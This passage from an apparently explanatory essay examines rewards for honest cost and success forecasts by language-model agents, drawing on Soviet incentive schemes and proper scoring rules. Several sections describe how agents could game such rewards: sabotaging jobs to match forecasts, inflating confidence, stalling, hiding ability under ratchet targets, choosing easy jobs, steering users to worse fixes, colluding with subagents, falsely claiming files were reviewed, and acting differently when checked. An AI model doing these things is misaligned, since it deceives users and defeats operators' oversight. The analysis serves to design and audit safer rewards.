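The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time, rising to only 47% after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning. On other tasks, the trained model's ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time in the simulated warehouse business, 57% of the time on search questions, and never on the coding tasks.

How often the model's ranges contained the true number of tokens still needed depended heavily on the width of the example ranges. When each example range was a tenth as wide as the number of tokens still needed, the model's ranges contained the true number 26% of the time. When the example ranges were all 1,000 tokens wide, this rose to over 90%, but the middle of the model's range was typically off by 170%. The developer therefore determines how reliable the ranges will be by choosing the example widths,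 perhaps without realising it, and a user who sees "2,000 to 2,400 tokens" can't tell which widths the developer chose.

Little of the training carried over to other tasks. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models between box puzzles and search questions, the models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their training task. The researchers suggest that the models mostly carried over the answer format. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model either called everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

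### Paying for a promised quantity

A range shows what a model expects, but a user often needs one number to rely on, such as how many files an agent will have reviewed by six o'clock. Economists have studied a similar problem in factories. When a manager's bonus depends on beating a target, the manager has a reason to persuade superiors that the factory can produce very little. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) analysed a Soviet reform, begun in 1971, that let the factory choose its own target and paid it more for choosing a higher one.

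Applied to the agent, and leaving out a fixed payment that doesn't affect its choice, the scheme works like this:

- the agent promises m files and earns β for each promised file;
- if it reviews more than m, it earns α for each extra file;
- if it reviews fewer than m, it loses γ for each missing file.

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. If the reward for an extra file were larger than the reward for a promised one, the agent would do best to promise nothing. If the penalty for a missing file were smaller than the reward for a promised one, the agent would do best to promise as many files as it could.

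To find the best promise, consider raising it by one small unit. If the agent delivers that unit, it earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If it falls short, it earns β but loses γ, a net loss of γ − β. Let F be the chance of falling short. Raising the promise is worthwhile until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − F)(β − α) = F(γ − β)

which gives

F = (β − α)/(γ − α)

With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 11, the best promise has a (2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 10% chance of falling short. If the agent will review between 20 and 40 files, with every number equally likely, its output falls below 22 in a tenth of cases, so it should promise 22.

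| Promise | Chance of falling short | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 files | 0% | 50.00 |
| 22 | 10% | 51.00 |
| 25 | 25% | 48.75 |
| 30 | 50% | 35.00 |

The agent expects to review 30 files on average, so a promise of 22 is cautious. A user who knows the coefficients can tell how cautious it is, because an agent that estimates its output correctly will keep such promises 90% of the time. The scheme penalises promising too much far more than promising too little. Promising 30 files instead of 22 would reduce the agent's reward by 16 units, while promising 20 would reduce it by only 1.

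This reward has the same form as RLCR. If the agent reviews y files, its pay can be rewritten as

βy − (β − α) × (files above the promise) − (γ − β) × (files below the promise)

The agent earns β for each unit it produces, minus a penalty for missing its promise in either direction. Statisticians use the same lopsided penalty, often called pinball loss, to fit forecasts that outcomes should exceed a chosen share of the time. Because α is positive, producing more always earns the agent more, so it has no reason to hold back work to match its promise.

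### What the coefficients should reflect

Weitzman recommends setting the coefficients in proportion to what each unit is worth. For the agent, β should reflect the value of a review the user can plan on, α the value of one that comes as a surprise, and γ the harm done when a review the user was counting on is missing. If the user can easily review a missing file, γ can be low and the agent can promise more, but if a contract depends on every file, γ should be high. Soviet standards required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. At those limits, a factory has a 50% chance of missing its best target, which makes the target a poor basis for planning if other factories depend on the output.

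The scheme also works for costs and deadlines, where a lower number is a bolder promise. In the earlier example of nine logged jobs, the longest took 40 minutes, and a new job of the same kind had a 10% chance of taking longer. An agent rewarded with coefficients of 1, 2 and 11 per minute would therefore promise 40 minutes. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, it would promise the median, 11 minutes, and be late about half the time.

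For a single job that either succeeds or fails, the agent should promise success only if its chance is above

(γ − β)/(γ − α)

With the same coefficients of 1, 2 and 11, this is 90%. An agent with a 60% chance of fixing a bug would get more reward on average by trying without making a promise, since an unpromised fix still receives a reward of 1. The scheme lets an agent accept a job without promising success.

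An agent that is falling short may be able to keep its promise through extra effort, such as spending more on computing. In Weitzman's analysis, the cost of that effort replaces γ if it is lower. If the agent can review each additional file for 3 units, its best promise rises from 22 files to 30. It would need extra effort in about half of cases, but the user could rely on getting all 30. An agent that dislikes risk will promise less than the formula suggests.

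### From factories to language models

Weitzman assumed that the manager cares only about the current period. In reality, a factory that did well could expect a harder target later, which gave it a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman thought the reform would weaken it but not remove it. Snowberger (1977) began to analyse it over two periods in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper. According to university lecture slides by Grigoriadis, letting factories propose higher targets did not work in practice because of this effect.

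A developer could avoid much of the problem by fixing the coefficients before training and scoring each job separately, so that good work on one job doesn't make it harder to earn reward on the next. The problem could return if an operator keeps tightening the terms for a deployed agent with a long memory.

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model on Weitzman's scheme. Lin and colleagues probably came closest by rewarding a model for narrow ranges that contained the true cost, but they didn't ask it for a number that a user could rely on. File reviews would make a good first test because software can count the files reviewed. The count would have to come from the agent's tool calls, since agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened.

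## How could a model game a reward for honest estimates?

An agent that states its chance of fixing a bug also controls how well it works on the bug. If its reward depends only on the forecast being right, it can forecast failure and then fail on purpose. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event, just as a weather forecaster cannot influence the rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

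### Failing on purpose

If the reward depends only on the squared error of a model's estimate, a model that honestly states its chance of success, p, has an average penalty of p(1 − p). This penalty is zero for both certain success and certain failure, so the model can game the reward by failing on purpose. With a 90% chance of success, its average penalty is 0.09 if it tries and states 90%, but zero if it states 0% and hands in an empty file.

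Now add a reward w for success. An honest model's average total becomes

wp − p(1 − p) = p(w − 1 + p)

A model that fails on purpose and forecasts a 0% chance of success scores 0. If it tries and forecasts honestly, its expected total is negative whenever its chance of success, p, is below 1 − w. A model whose best achievable chance is below that level therefore scores better by failing on purpose. For example, if w is 0.5 and the model's best chance is 30%, trying yields an expected total of 0.3 × (0.5 − 1 + 0.3) = −0.06.

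| Best achievable chance | Average total with w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

With w = 1, the value RLCR uses, the total is p². This is positive whenever p is above zero and rises with p, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. The reward for success has to be this large to offset the penalty of almost 1 that a model gets when it honestly states almost 0% and then succeeds by luck.

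The result assumes that the grader recognises success correctly, that the developer scores each job separately, that the model can't choose its jobs, and that the forecast doesn't itself affect the outcome. It also assumes that attempts carry no penalty. If the developer deducts 0.04 from the reward for the computing an attempt uses, RLCR makes trying worthwhile only when p² is above 0.04, so the chance of success must be above 20%. Raising w to 2 lowers that cut-off to about 4%.

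### What trained models have done

Models have learned to fail this way, at least on short questions. In a toy problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, but the same reward didn't produce this behaviour on HotpotQA. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* later found the behaviour on practical datasets and named it confidence reward hacking. Models did this on some questions and answered others properly. Rewards that met the paper's conditions, which for squared error amount to w ≥ 1, resisted it.

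A model doesn't need to plan any of this. If giving up on hard questions scores better, training makes giving up more common.

Even a safe reward doesn't guarantee that a model will keep trying, as Xuan and colleagues' smallest agent showed under RLCR.

There seems to be no published case of an agent sabotaging a long job to protect its forecast. The evidence for the other kinds of gaming below comes from theory and from people's behaviour at work.

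### Forecasts that change the outcome

Companies that ask their own staff for forecasts face the same risk of sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the example of an in-house betting market on whether a product launch will succeed, which may reward an employee for ruining the launch. They worked out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays for the forecast. They also proved that, in the worst case, the cost of a protected scheme relative to an unprotected one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, presumably because each person who could ruin the launch needs their own stake in its success.

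In training, reward is only a number, so a developer can raise w without paying anything, although accuracy then counts for relatively less.

A forecast can also change the outcome without any sabotage, because people act on it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after the forecaster announces it. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. They prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%.

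For example, suppose an operator gives more computing to jobs an agent is confident about, so that the agent's real chance of success is 48% plus a fifth of the chance it states. The only accurate forecast is 60%. Under squared error alone, the agent scores best by stating 63%, which makes its real chance about 61%. Under RLCR, it scores best by stating 80%, which makes its real chance only 64%. RLCR's added reward for success, which prevents sabotage, increases the exaggeration because stating a higher chance brings in more computing and makes success more likely.

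For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the developer wants, if the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly where the penalty for errors is small. With three or more outcomes, such as "tonight", "tomorrow" and "never", no proper scoring rule can do this.

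Changing the training procedure works better in theory. The developer can fit the forecasts to outcomes that have already happened, collect new outcomes and repeat, so that the model is never rewarded for changing the result through its forecast. In the computing example, an agent that first forecasts 50% would move to 58%, then 59.6%, and eventually settle at 60%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a similar model and found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, though only for yes-or-no forecasts. All these proofs assume a forecaster that maximises its expected score, and Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that it knows exactly how its forecast affects the outcome. The proofs do not show whether a language model would learn to exploit that effect.

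### Slowing down to match an estimate

An agent that estimates 40 minutes and finishes in 20 can make its estimate perfect by waiting another 20 minutes before it reports. A squared-error penalty rewards it for doing so. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, studied this problem in software teams, where a worker helps to predict how long a task will take and then controls how long it does take. One of their solutions scores an estimate m and an actual time t as

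2tm − m² − kt

where k is more than twice the longest time the job could take. On average, the first two terms are largest when m equals the expected time, so the agent should estimate honestly. Each extra minute changes the score by 2m − k, which is always negative, so it should also finish as soon as it can. If the job can't take more than 60 minutes and k is 130, an agent that estimated 40 minutes scores −2,600 by finishing in 20 and −3,600 by waiting until 40.

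Allowing an agent to update its forecast creates further problems. If its score is the average over all its forecasts, it can submit dozens just before finishing, when it is almost certain when it will finish. If it has to forecast at fixed intervals, it may slow down to fit in another accurate forecast. Bacon and colleagues left this problem unsolved. Hathidara's agent forecasts at every step, but the training credits each accuracy score only to the step where the agent made that forecast, which should remove the reason to prolong a run.

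IBM has used a scoring system of this kind since 2009. Managers recorded how much effort they expected a task to need, the company compared this with the actual time, and top scorers received recognition. According to Bacon and colleagues, the data contain some evidence of collusion, although much of the information was self-reported. A manager can predict a long time and a worker can take exactly that long, so both look accurate. An agent that supervises subagents could in principle collude with them in the same way.

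### Hiding ability to keep targets low

A reward that prevents sabotage on each job can still encourage an agent to hold back over a series of jobs. Soviet factories faced the same problem, known as the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses it as a trade-off between a higher reward now and harder targets later.

Suppose an agent's daily reward is the number of files it reviews minus its target. For every file above the target, the operator raises all later targets by a tenth of a file. An extra file then adds 1 to today's reward and subtracts 0.1 from the reward on each remaining day. With more than ten days left, the agent gets more total reward by stopping at its target. If the operator also uses the agent's estimates to set targets, the agent can increase its reward by giving low estimates.

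People do hold back in these conditions, but not always. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers based on nine annual surveys, reports that firms raised targets after good performance, yet those managers then found their targets easier to meet, especially where firms could make credible long-term commitments. A higher target discourages effort only if it rises faster than the person's ability to meet it.

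An operator can remove the incentive to hold back by promising never to tighten the terms, but then has to keep rewarding the agent for improvements that have become routine. Competition between agents might also help, though copies of the same model might all hold back in the same way.

### Easy jobs and vague promises

An agent that can choose its jobs can raise its average score without forecasting any better. Suppose it has a 95% chance of success on each of ten easy jobs and a 60% chance on each of ten hard ones. Under RLCR, it averages 0.63 per job if it does all of them and 0.90 if it declines the hard ones. An operator who ranks agents by average score therefore encourages them to avoid hard jobs. Ranking them by total score removes this incentive as long as the agent has time for every job, because each hard job still adds 0.36 on average.

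The problem is more serious when an agent advises the user. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an adviser rewarded for accuracy has a reason to steer people towards actions with predictable results. For example, a quick patch might be worth $50 to the user and have a 95% chance of working, while a proper rewrite might be worth $100 and have a 60% chance. The rewrite is better for the user, averaging $60 compared with $47.50. But the agent's average RLCR reward is 0.90 for the patch and 0.36 for the rewrite, so it gains by recommending the patch.

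An agent can make a promise hard to break by wording it vaguely. If it promises to "improve the error handling", almost any change could count as success, so it can state a 100% chance of success and earn the full reward for both success and accuracy. The operator can prevent this by deciding what will count as success before the agent answers, and by giving no reward for promises that nobody can check. However, someone must then write a test for every job, and the agent may stop offering useful work that is hard to test, such as investigating a problem.

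### Remedies and their costs

A developer can train a separate model to make the forecast in the agent's place. This model can't make a low forecast come true, because it doesn't do the work. As with the judge that Damani and colleagues trained, the developer has to train and run two models. The agent can also sway the predictor if the predictor reads the agent's account of its progress, and the predictor's forecasts can still change the outcome if the operator acts on them. To address this last problem, Hudson proposes having several predictors compete so that one gains only what another loses, which removes the incentive to steer the operator's decision.

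Another option is to score the forecast against repeated attempts. The model states its chance of success in one session and tries the job many times in others, where it can't see the forecast and only success earns a reward. Failing on purpose would then lower its reward for the attempts. But a few attempts give a noisy measure. If the true chance is 60%, the success rate over six attempts is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and over 32 attempts by about 9. The method also takes many times more computing and doesn't suit jobs with lasting effects, such as paying an invoice.

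Rewarding the value delivered can make the rewrite a better choice for the agent than the patch. The developer can reward the agent with the value of a success, minus a smaller penalty for inaccuracy, say $10 times the squared error. The patch then earns about $47 on average and the rewrite about $58. Simply multiplying the RLCR reward by the job's value would still favor the patch, at about $45 to $36. To prevent sabotage, the $10 multiplier must not exceed the value of the least valuable job. This approach has two drawbacks: somebody has to put a dollar value on each job, and a small penalty may not teach the agent to forecast well.

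RLCR already rewards value to users in a limited sense. Imagine many users whose break-even thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A user with threshold t delegates only when the agent's stated confidence q is above t, then gains 2(1 − t) if the job succeeds and loses 2t if it fails. The users' average gain is 2q − q² when the job succeeds and −q² when it fails, which is the RLCR reward. An agent that states 0% and fails attracts no users, so its reward is zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves that every reward that meets its conditions is a weighted mixture of such gains, apart from fixed amounts that are never larger for failure than for success. A developer who knows what is at stake for the users could therefore give more weight to the thresholds that matter to them.

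Developers can check for gaming under any reward by training a second copy of the model on success alone and comparing how many unseen tasks each copy completes. This kind of comparison exposed the problem in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, but smaller drops in the success rate are harder to detect. A developer needs nearly 400 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%. A drop also doesn't show whether the model is holding back or has lost the skill, and a model that recognises the check may behave differently in real work.
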